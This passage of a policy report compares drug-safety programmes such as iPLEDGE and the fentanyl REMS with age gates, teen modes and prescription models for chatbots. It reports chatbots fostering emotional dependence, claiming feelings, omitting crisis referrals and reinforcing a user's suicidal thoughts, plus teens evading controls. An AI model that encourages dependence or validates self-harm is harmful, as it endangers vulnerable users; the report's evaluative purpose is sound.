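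Reported fetal exposures under the American thalidomide programme have been rare, but this is weaker evidence that the restrictions work than it seems. Myeloma mostly affects older people, so relatively few patients could become pregnant, and even a much looser programme would have had few exposures. Preventing exposures is harder with isotretinoin because many of its users are teenagers and young women.

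The monthly routine resembles iPLEDGE. NCODA (2026), an American association for cancer care professionals, explains that the prescriber completes a survey to obtain an authorisation number and sends the number to a certified specialty pharmacy. The pharmacy can supply at most 28 days of treatment, without refills, and only when the patient has seven days' supply or less left. This prevents patients from building up a stock, but it leaves about a week to complete the steps before the medicine runs out. Patients with myeloma may repeat the routine for years, compared with a few months for patients with acne, and a missed authorisation interrupts their cancer treatment.

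FDA closely monitors whether people follow the rules. In a letter on lenalidomide, it requires the manufacturer to report prescriptions from uncertified prescribers, drugs dispensed by uncertified pharmacies or to patients who weren't enrolled, and any case where a pharmacy bypassed authorisation. The manufacturer must also explain the cause of each failure and its response. These records can reveal a weak point before anyone is harmed, but they can't show that each required step is worth keeping.

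The changes FDA demanded on 23 November 2026 go beyond home testing. Patients would no longer complete a survey before starting treatment, and women who cannot become pregnant would no longer repeat one every six months. Everyone who could become pregnant would still need a confirmed negative pregnancy test before each supply. According to OncLive, FDA's announcement mentioned no change to counselling, enrolment, prescriber certification or pharmacies' duties.

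FDA said these programmes "can be less burdensome than historically required" and cited the lighter rules it had already accepted for iberdomide. But it had approved iberdomide only three months earlier, too recently for the drug's programme to provide much evidence on fetal exposures. The case for the change rests mainly on the judgement that surveys and clinic visits add little once a patient has a negative test. FDA set no deadline, and the existing rules for all three drugs remain in force until it approves the manufacturers' revisions.

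## Restricting access to chatbots

A pharmacist can refuse to supply isotretinoin without an authorisation number. A company that hosts its own chatbot could refuse a user just as effectively, since every message passes through its computers. But companies have no reliable way to identify the people a chatbot would harm, so they have mostly sorted users by age. The deaths of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, in particular drew attention to teenagers.

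### The available gates

An access gate is a check on who may use a service, a model or a feature. Many gates depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A company can ask for a date of birth, predict age from behaviour, or require a selfie or an identity document. It can then close the accounts of users it takes for minors, move those users to a separate version, remove one feature or limit their hours. Alternatively, it can give everyone a restricted version and lift the restrictions only for users who prove that they qualify.

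| Gate | What it stops | Whom it wrongly restricts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared age | Use by minors who answer honestly | Almost nobody | A date of birth |
| Age prediction | Use by some minors who claim to be adults | Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's | Every user's activity times, habits and topics |
| Selfie or identity document | Use by most minors who have no adult's help | Adults who have no document or won't share one | An image of a face or a document |
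| Separate version | Certain kinds of reply, such as romantic role play | Adults taken for minors | An age for each account |
| Removal of one feature | All use of that feature by the group | Members of the group who used it safely | An age for each account |
| Time limit | Long or late use of one account | People who need help outside the permitted hours | Times of use |
| Verified access to a less restricted version | Use of riskier features by unverified people | Eligible people who can't or won't prove it | Proof of age or profession |

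Companies usually combine several checks. OpenAI asks ChatGPT users for their age at sign-up, predicts the age of those who claim to be adults, and offers a selfie check to adults who think the prediction is wrong. Most users therefore never have to send a picture of themselves, but OpenAI has to analyse everyone's behaviour to predict their age.

Proof of age is harder to fake than a typed-in date of birth, but an error has larger consequences. A commentator quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* points out that a teenager who passes the check as an adult leaves the teen version entirely. A teenager who uses someone else's face or document could therefore lose the protection permanently.

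### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025). After the cutoff, they could still make videos and stories with the characters, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that they could reread old chats.

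In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company also cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter can block a reply about self-harm, but a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot without ever receiving a reply the filter would block. Removing the whole feature deals with that problem, but also takes the feature away from every teenager who used it without trouble.

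Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and reduced access gradually, which was probably kinder to attached users than OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025.

To find minors, the company initially estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a fuller system that combines an in-house prediction model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona. Choice of character is weak evidence of age on its own, because many adults also like cartoon heroes.

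Children continued to use Character.AI after the restriction. When the company announced it, minors made up about 10 per cent of the platform's 20 million users, or about 2 million people. A year later, the company reported in legal filings that it had roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and minors could still use the platform for videos and stories. The figures do not show how many minors still chatted through accounts that the company took for adults', or whether those who stopped chatting were safer.

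Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation, and told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Losing teenage chat probably hurt the company, but the chief executive's explanation does not single it out as the cause.

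The bankruptcy also showed a risk of collecting data about users. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer for its consumer platform, which will keep operating. The sale excludes minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). But a company can exclude only the minors it knows about. If it had mistaken a 15-year-old for an adult, that user's conversations would presumably go to the new owner.

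### How well ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages in September 2025, after Raine's parents had sued, and began introducing the system in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use the service over time and the age they have given. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for minors. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona.

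OpenAI did not publish error rates with that announcement. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays the best available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so a 12 per cent error rate would give about 12 million of them access to the adult version.

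The opposite error, mistaking adults for minors, is harder to quantify. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and saw the remedy as an invasion of privacy, but it gives no error rate. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and the system identifies 88 per cent of the minors. If it misjudged 1 per cent of adults, it would restrict 9 million of them, and about 91 per cent of all restricted users would be minors. If it misjudged 5 per cent, it would restrict 45 million adults, and the share of minors would fall to 66 per cent.

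Even the worse of these results is far better than the 12 per cent in the earlier screening example, because minors are much more common than users planning suicide. A mistake also does less harm, since a misjudged adult loses access to some content until they send a selfie. Age is much easier to detect than suicidal planning, which helps to explain why companies use it, but it is a much worse predictor of who will come to harm.

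Age prediction can also have a low average error rate and still fail in the cases that matter most. Teenagers who give their real age go straight to the teen version, so prediction matters only for those who lie, yet OpenAI uses the stated age as one of its signals. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an independent assessment by Common Sense Media from October 2026, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent roughly 1,000 different prompts about locker combinations, puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged it.

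If the system missed 12 per cent of such accounts at random, the chance of it missing three out of three would be less than 0.2 per cent. Either it performs much worse when someone claims to be an adult, or the test accounts were unusual. They were new, adults were operating them, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. The test can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a plain statement of age in conversation did not trigger the gate. OpenAI could presumably fix that more easily than improve its predictions from someone's hours of use.

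### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. OpenAI applies it automatically to anyone who gives an age in that range or whose predicted age is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The version also restricts content about self-harm and eating disorders, encourages pupils to work out answers themselves and reminds them to take breaks. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but according to Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026), parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts.

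Child-safety experts objected mainly to the lack of evidence. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained that OpenAI had not published either error rate for its age prediction, and expected teenagers to look for ways around it. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said there was no mechanism to hold the company to its promises. He also wanted protective settings such as time limits to be on by default, because most parents never use optional controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky nonetheless favoured distinct versions for minors in principle.

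Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Child psychiatrists had picked out 201 mental-health prompts that called for a referral to help. The results below come from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
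| A specific type of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is about six replies and could be due to chance. The drop in hotline referrals was larger and concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use. Psychiatrists and other specialists who reviewed the replies judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before.

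Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these differences. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, teenagers were less likely to receive a hotline number in September than in July, although OpenAI had advertised stronger protection.

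The assessment found almost no change on dependence. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, crushes and everyday life from accounts aged 13 and 17. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role play, but it still named a favourite colour and talked about what it enjoyed. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT had given the same answer before the launch. The testers also found no difference between the responses to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

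Time controls were also weak. The app shut down completely during scheduled hours without ChatGPT, but a teenager could get back in by changing the device's time zone. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two reminders to take a break, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. A control meant to reduce dependence should count a person's total use, since someone can spend a whole evening with a chatbot across several conversations.

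Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have been completed before parental controls were fully active. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports this reply and notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. OpenAI's objection is relevant to the alerts sent to parents, but it does not explain why the adult-registered accounts stayed in adult mode or why the chatbot still talked like a friend.

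### Adults at risk and verified access

An age gate does not protect vulnerable adults. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) list the death of a Belgian father whose suicidal thoughts a companion chatbot had reinforced, alongside the deaths of Setzer and Raine. They treat vulnerability as varying with a person's circumstances and relationships. On that view, a 40-year-old in the month after a divorce may be in more danger than most 16-year-olds, and an age check would not detect this. They call access gates and content filters "locks and blocks", and argue that regulators must also tackle harmful features of the relationship between user and chatbot and hold companies accountable for it.

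One response is to give everyone the safer version, as Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University proposes in Koh's *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026). This would protect adults in crisis and teenagers who lie about their age, without collecting data to verify anyone's age. Adults would lose some freedom unless the company also offered a less restricted version to people who proved their age. Only those who wanted that version would have to provide a selfie or a document.

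OpenAI planned such a version, an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. Its advisory board on well-being voted unanimously against it in January 2026, and staff warned that users could become emotionally dependent. The Decoder reports that the company has postponed adult mode indefinitely but still intends to launch it. The 12 per cent error rate was a serious obstacle, because a less restricted version would leave each minor mistaken for an adult worse off than before. Proof of adulthood would not have resolved the concern about dependence, which also applies to adults.

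AI companies run verified tiers for cybersecurity professionals. Once the company has checked who they are, they can get help with security testing that the ordinary service refuses. Those tiers are meant to prevent attacks on other people, so they are evidence only that a company can operate different levels of access. An engineer can point to an employer and a job that requires the tool, but it is hard to imagine what a person would present to prove that they are not at risk of delusion.

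### Why the loop does not close

iPLEDGE can work as a closed loop because patients have no lawful source of isotretinoin outside it. Pharmacists bypassed its authorisation step for at most 2 in every 10,000 prescriptions, whereas ChatGPT's age prediction reportedly misjudged 12 in every 100 minors. The two figures measure different failures, yet one is at least 600 times the other.

Better prediction would narrow that gap but would not close the loop, because there are several other ways to reach a chatbot:

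- **Rival services.** Koh found no consistent approach among the main companies in August 2026. Anthropic required an account and disabled those it judged to belong to minors, while anyone could start a conversation with Google's Gemini without an account, so its protections for registered teenagers did not reach them.
- **Shared accounts.** A selfie shows who was holding the phone during the check. It can't show who is typing a month later on a parent's laptop.
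- **Programming interfaces.** A developer can build a model into other software, with a different age check or none.
- **Open-weight models.** No company can check the age of someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

Some of these routes take more effort than others. A 13-year-old can open another website in seconds but is unlikely to rent a server to run a model. A restriction that stops only casual use may still be worthwhile, particularly if harm tends to develop from ordinary use, as it did in most reported cases of delusion. It will help people already attached to a chatbot less, because they have the strongest reason to get around it.

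A check on the device would cover more of the routes. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a flag that parents could set once on a child's phone or computer. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and prefers the flag partly because chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information. Singapore already places a similar duty on app stores for some kinds of app.

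Operating systems and app stores are the closest equivalent to a pharmacy for chatbots, because most users reach most services through a few of them. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switched it on, and it would do nothing on a borrowed device.

### Where excluded users go

Koh warns that, without consistent age checks, users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. The warning is plausible, but Koh gives no figures. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia. This shows how many people a restriction can affect, but not where they went next.

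The clearest examples of substitution are the replacements that some GPT-4o users built for themselves, which show that attached users will go to some trouble to recover a particular style of conversation. These replacements lack the protections ChatGPT applied, such as switching models when a conversation became sensitive, unless their builders add them. It is unknown how many people built replacements or whether any of them came to harm.

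The earlier comparison per user shows that a company would need to find out how many blocked users move to a substitute and how its risk compares with the original chatbot's. Suppose a gate blocks a group of teenagers whose risk of grave harm from the original chatbot is *h*. If a share *m* of them move to a substitute that harms them at rate *k*, the group's risk becomes *mk*, so the gate reduces harm only if *mk* is smaller than *h*. If half of the teenagers move, the gate reduces harm only if the substitute is less than twice as dangerous as the original. If nine in ten move, the substitute must be less than about 11 per cent more dangerous.

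A teenager who loses open-ended chat, or dislikes the teen version, can register again as an adult on the same service instead of switching to another company's. They then have fewer protections than they would in a teen version with milder restrictions that they were willing to keep using. A company could look for this, for instance by checking whether new adult accounts appear on devices that minors had used the week before. The search would intrude on users' privacy, but without something like it the company can't tell whether teenage use has really fallen.

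### People with little other support

Fraser and colleagues find that companion chatbots often complement human relationships and support people through stress, loss or limited access to social resources. They also reject the stereotype of users as socially deficient, since loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. Still, some users have few alternatives, and they lose the most when access is restricted. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey cited by TechRepublic, 33 per cent of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. Some of them could probably have talked to a person and preferred not to, but others may have had no one else to talk to.

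Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* argues that restrictions could put more children at risk by removing the support chatbots provide. It cites a study of women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones, where daily use of a chatbot called Friend was associated with drops of 30 per cent in anxiety scores and 35 per cent in depression scores, compared with 45 and 50 per cent for psychotherapy three times a week. It also cites research in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

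The Ukrainian study is good evidence for offering a chatbot where therapy is unavailable, though therapy worked better where women could get it. It offers little evidence about teenagers who talk to invented characters for hours, and in the longer experiment described earlier, heavier use of companion chatbots was associated with more loneliness. The strength of Reason's argument therefore depends on what a restriction leaves in place. Closing a minor's account removes the good conversations along with the bad. Character.AI kept its videos and stories but removed conversation, which was presumably what an isolated teenager relied on.

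A separate version for teenagers can let them keep talking to the chatbot without romance, claims of feeling or invitations to stay in the conversation. It can also direct them to a person who can help, which a company can't do for users it has shut out. ChatGPT for Teens follows this design, but Common Sense Media reports that it still encourages attachment and omits a hotline from most replies to teenagers who need a referral.

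## Certifying professionals and informing users

An age gate sorts people by age, which software can estimate. When no such fact identifies the patients at risk, drug regulators often rely on a professional to judge each case, and require training or a signed commitment before that professional can prescribe the drug. The training should change what doctors know, which patients they choose and how they treat them. But doctors can learn the rules and still give a drug to the wrong patients, as many did with fast-acting fentanyl.

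### What a prescriber signs

Certification usually combines a standard of competence with a set of promises. One example is the programme for mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. GenBioPro (2026), which makes a generic version, filed the programme's text as a court exhibit. A certified prescriber must be able to date a pregnancy, recognise one outside the womb, and make sure the patient can reach a hospital equipped for transfusion and resuscitation. The prescriber also promises to explain the risks, answer questions, sign an agreement form with the patient and hand over a copy with the Medication Guide. A manufacturer can easily check that the prescriber has signed, but not how well they explained the risks.

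### Fast-acting fentanyl

The fentanyl products were lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver the drug through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already took other opioids around the clock. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and a dose that relieves pain in someone used to opioids can stop the breathing of someone who isn't. The programme defined opioid tolerance as at least a week of regular treatment at or above a set dose, such as 60 mg of oral morphine a day. Pharmacy records could therefore show, at least roughly, whether a patient met the safe-use condition.

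The programme began in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to enrol and take training every two years, and patients had to renew a signed agreement just as often, according to *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a review by the health department's inspector general. The manufacturers surveyed prescribers, pharmacists and patients on whether they understood the rules.

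In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents on the programme. The documents let them compare what prescribers knew with what insurance claims showed.

| Measure | Time since launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers who knew the drugs were ruled out for patients without tolerance | 12 months | 87.4% |
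| The same question | 60 months | 91.8% |
| Patients on the drugs who lacked tolerance, from claims | 48 months | 51% (12,916 of 25,322) |
| The same measure, product by product | 60 months | 34.6% to 55.4% |
| Prescribers removed for inappropriate prescribing | Up to 60 months | None reported |

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. The manufacturers closed each survey at about 300 answers. Over the years, only 5.8 per cent of the prescribers they contacted had responded, and those who respond may be more careful than the rest. Claims also miss opioids that a patient received in hospital or paid for in cash, so some patients who looked opioid-intolerant were not. Even so, a great deal of data would have to be missing for the 51 per cent figure to be reassuring.

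Some doctors knew the approved use and disagreed with it. In the 48-month survey, 34 per cent of prescribers said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic non-cancer pain, which was outside the approved label but not forbidden. Their most common reasons were that the drugs worked, that they worked fast and that other medicines had failed. More training about the label would do little to change the minds of doctors who reason this way.

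FDA also weakened the only promise about the individual patient. The original agreement form included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement. FDA then replaced the statement with one saying that the signer understood which patients count as tolerant, so a doctor could sign truthfully and still prescribe to someone without tolerance.

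Enforcement had a similar weakness. The manufacturers planned to warn, suspend and remove prescribers who broke the rules, but they looked for violations mainly in call-centre reports, the programme's own records and enquiries to the people involved. These sources revealed no cases of prescribing to patients without tolerance, while the claims suggested nearly 13,000. FDA kept asking for better data and did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was failing to meet its overall goal.

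The manufacturers' reports had no figures from before the programme, so they can't show whether it improved anything. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, compared prescribing before and after it began, using claims from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. They projected the trend from before March 2012 forward and compared it with what happened. Before the programme, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by about six percentage points when the programme began and went on falling.

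Total prescribing fell by 27 per cent at the launch, then began rising about a year later and returned to its old level, with fewer doctors writing the prescriptions. Opioid prescribing in general did not fall in the same way in March 2012, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the drop. Patients without cancer received 72 per cent of the prescriptions over the whole period, and that share did not clearly change.

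Fleischman and colleagues, one of whom worked at FDA, report a lower share of patients without opioid tolerance than the manufacturers did, partly because they defined tolerance more generously. They searched as far back as 90 days for enough opioid use, while the manufacturers required seven continuous days of treatment immediately before the prescription. The two sets of results are compatible. Certification probably improved doctors' choice of patients but still left thousands of people exposed to a danger that checking their prescription history could have revealed.

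FDA eventually required something close to that check. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024) explains that from December 2020 prescribers had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to check for changes each time they dispensed. This was a better design because prescribers had to document a fact about the patient instead of attesting that they understood the rule. There was little chance to see how well it worked, because few patients were left. More than 42,000 had enrolled by the end of 2016, but fewer than 150 were still on the drugs by August 2024, when the manufacturers announced that they would stop production. FDA says it did not ask them to stop.

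### Voluntary training

For long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone and morphine, FDA chose a much lighter programme in 2012. Manufacturers had to pay for courses, but doctors did not have to take them. Heyward, Olson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, examined 9,739 pages of documents on the results. The goal was to train 60 per cent of 320,000 prescribers within four years. By 2016, 88,316 (27.6 per cent) had completed a course.

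Doctors who had taken a course answered 85 per cent of the questions in a later survey correctly, against 80 per cent for the comparison group. This small difference is hard to interpret because only 631 of about 20,000 invited doctors completed the survey, and those who volunteer for a course may have known more to begin with. But a third of the comparison group said they had taken the training too, which would make the course's effect look smaller than it was.

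Five years after the programme began, FDA and the manufacturers still could not tell whether trained doctors prescribed differently. Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments* explains that the manufacturers had no access to the list of people who completed the courses, so they couldn't match training with prescriptions. Long-acting opioid prescribing declined slowly, but the decline had begun before the programme, and other efforts to reduce opioid use were under way. FDA could fully assess only two of its eight planned measures: how many doctors enrolled and whether the courses followed its outline. In 2018 FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers, which is easier to measure but much less important.

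The HHS Office of Inspector General urged FDA to make opioid training compulsory, but FDA did not agree. The office also pointed out that some opioid manufacturers had used deceptive marketing that undermined the safety messages they were paying for. A two-hour course can't counteract a sales force's marketing for long.

Guidance can also change behaviour too much. The review *Opioid deprescribing* notes that a 2023 law made training on substance use disorders compulsory for American clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs. It also reports that after the 2016 federal opioid guideline suggested dose thresholds, some institutions treated them as hard limits, and some patients had their opioids cut abruptly or lost their doctor. The review links this to more suicides and more use of illicit opioids. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by training its model to end any conversation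 that mentions suicide.

One of FDA's later changes relies less on people remembering a course. According to FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, since 2025 manufacturers have had to give pharmacies prepaid envelopes on request, so that patients can mail leftover opioids away for disposal. The envelopes make safe disposal easier for people who already know they shouldn't keep the pills.

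### The mifepristone form

Researchers seldom test REMS forms by experiment, but a group led by Daniel Grossman of the University of California, San Francisco, tested the mifepristone agreement this way. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the trial's registry entry, which lists 637 participants at five American clinics between January and October 2025. All were seeking a medication abortion or receiving mifepristone for a miscarriage, and all first received the clinic's standard counselling and the Medication Guide. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer 12 questions either before or after reading and signing the form. The questions covered how to take the drugs, how well they work, side effects, serious risks and when to seek medical care.

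RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a trial in JAMA Internal Medicine in which patients who had already signed the form knew no more than those who had not. Because patients were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than any of the opioid surveys. However, the trial tested what the form adds to counselling and a leaflet, and the form might add more where counselling is poor. The researchers asked their questions on the same day, so the trial can't show whether a signed copy at home helps someone who starts bleeding heavily a week later. They registered the trial in May 2026, after it had ended, so readers can't confirm from the registry that they chose the outcome measure in advance.

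FDA's own reviewers had expected this result in 2016. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation*, a legal article, recounts that they called the form "duplicative" of the Medication Guide and ordinary informed consent, and recommended dropping it. The FDA commissioner overruled them because he thought the form would not interfere with access and would give additional assurance that patients knew the risks. This was unusual, according to *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026), a review of 5,239 pages of FDA documents, which concludes that the agency generally followed the approach its scientists favoured. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports that FDA kept the form again when it reassessed the programme in 2021, but dropped the rule that patients must collect the drug in person.

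A different trial suggests that a document's content matters more than the signature. FDA has proposed a one-page information sheet for all prescriptions. Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025), in *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, point out that the sheet need not mention a drug's benefits or state how large its risks and benefits are. A warning that "serious bleeding may occur" is hard to act on when the reader can't tell whether it happens to one patient in ten or one in a thousand. The trial compared FDA's sheet with the researchers' own version, which gave figures for mifepristone's risks and benefits. People who read the version with figures were better informed and felt better equipped to decide, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version*.

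### Valproate and the second signature

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. About one in ten children exposed to it in the womb has a major birth defect, and three or four in ten have developmental problems. But it is the only drug that controls some patients' seizures, and uncontrolled seizures can be fatal, so withdrawing it would also lead to deaths.

Since 2018 the European Union has required a pregnancy prevention programme for women and girls who take valproate and could become pregnant. They must use effective contraception and see a specialist at least once a year. At each annual review, the patient and the specialist go through a risk acknowledgement form and both sign it. Britain introduced a similar programme in the same year and tightened it in January 2024. Two specialists must now independently agree that no other treatment is effective or tolerable before anyone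 under 55, male or female, starts valproate. Women who already take it need a second specialist's signature at their next annual review to continue.

The annual form mainly confirms that a conversation took place. Requiring a second specialist can change the decision itself, because a doctor who habitually prescribes valproate has to persuade a colleague that the patient needs it. It also means patients wait longer for treatment where specialists are scarce. English health records show that fewer pregnancies were exposed to valproate after 2018, though some still were. Fewer women of childbearing age were also taking the drug, so the decline does not show that those who stayed on it became safer.

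### A chatbot on prescription

On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should judge a hypothetical prescription chatbot, a language model that would treat adults with major depression at home in place of a human therapist. FDA had not yet approved any mental-health device based on generative AI. McKay (2025), in *A New Mental Health Rx?*, reports that the committee was more comfortable with this case than with chatbots for children or chatbots sold without a prescription. When FDA staff raised the idea of prescribing one to depressed children, the members were silent until the chair said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

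*FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the committee's conditions in detail. Many have close counterparts in drug programmes.

| Condition for the therapy chatbot | Nearest counterpart for a drug |
|---|---|
| A clinician screens the patient for other conditions before use | A safe-use condition |
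| Clinicians supervise use first, and the chatbot works more independently only as evidence allows | Supply only in certain health care settings |
| One tap connects the patient to a person, under a plan made in advance | Trained staff on site to treat a reaction |
| Limits on how long the patient uses it | A 30-day supply without refills |
| Patients and clinicians can both report harm | Adverse event reports |
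| Plain-language labels and reminders of what the chatbot is for | A Medication Guide |

The committee also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, so that the results would reflect the patients who would use the product. This is sensible but uncomfortable, because it means testing the chatbot on some people likely to be at higher risk. John Torous, a psychiatrist, suggested comparing a therapy chatbot with a chatbot that talks about the weather, or with a mindfulness app, rather than with no treatment. Such a trial would show whether the therapy itself helps or people just feel better after talking to a chatbot.

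Prescribing a chatbot would add a diagnosis, a stated use, and someone who knows the patient's other treatment, all of which general-purpose products lack. But screening by medical history would miss some people at risk, including those who have a first episode of psychosis after the doctor has seen them. The patient may also talk to the chatbot every night between appointments that are a few weeks apart.

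The fentanyl programme suggests how to design the prescriber's part. The company would probably learn little from a form on which clinicians state that they understand the risk of delusion. Before renewing access, it could instead require them to record the patient's depression score and answer to a direct question about suicide, and it could check that the entries exist. Clinicians could still fill in the boxes carelessly, but they would at least have to make a claim about a particular patient.

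Supervision through a clinic also raises the question of who keeps records of the conversations. Several advisers worried that a leak could ruin someone's reputation or career, and Thomas Maddox, a committee member, thought it "absolutely incorrect" to leave the records with technology companies. But a company that can't see any conversations can't find faults in its product. Before any patient uses the system, someone has to decide who may read which conversations.

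### Loosening supervision in stages

FDA's advisers wanted a therapy chatbot to gain independence only as evidence allowed. A regulator could arrange this in stages. Suppose, as a simpler case, that a regulator lets an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it can't prescribe isotretinoin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the AI's decisions after it makes them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

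The stages allow the AI more freedom as evidence accumulates, but they involve few cases. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). After 500 cases without one, it could still be 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for a skin cream, where most mistakes cause irritation and a patient can stop using it, but not for a therapy chatbot. If a chatbot gravely harmed one user in 10,000 (the invented rate in the earlier comparison of options), there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such harm among the first 500 users.

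A therapy chatbot would therefore need far more supervised patients, or supervisors who look for warning signs that are more common than the harm itself, such as replies that endorse a delusion. The count of supervised patients should also start again whenever the company makes a large change to the model, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Why most chatbot use has no prescriber

A patient has to ask a clinician for isotretinoin, but most chatbot users don't have to ask anyone for access. Many also don't start with a mental-health purpose that a clinician could assess. They might open an account to write a letter and return months later to talk about a divorce. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told FDA's committee that in one study, about half of chatbot users said they had used one for some kind of psychological support. No clinician chose the product for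 them, and approving a therapy chatbot would not change that unless people preferred it to the free one already on their phones.

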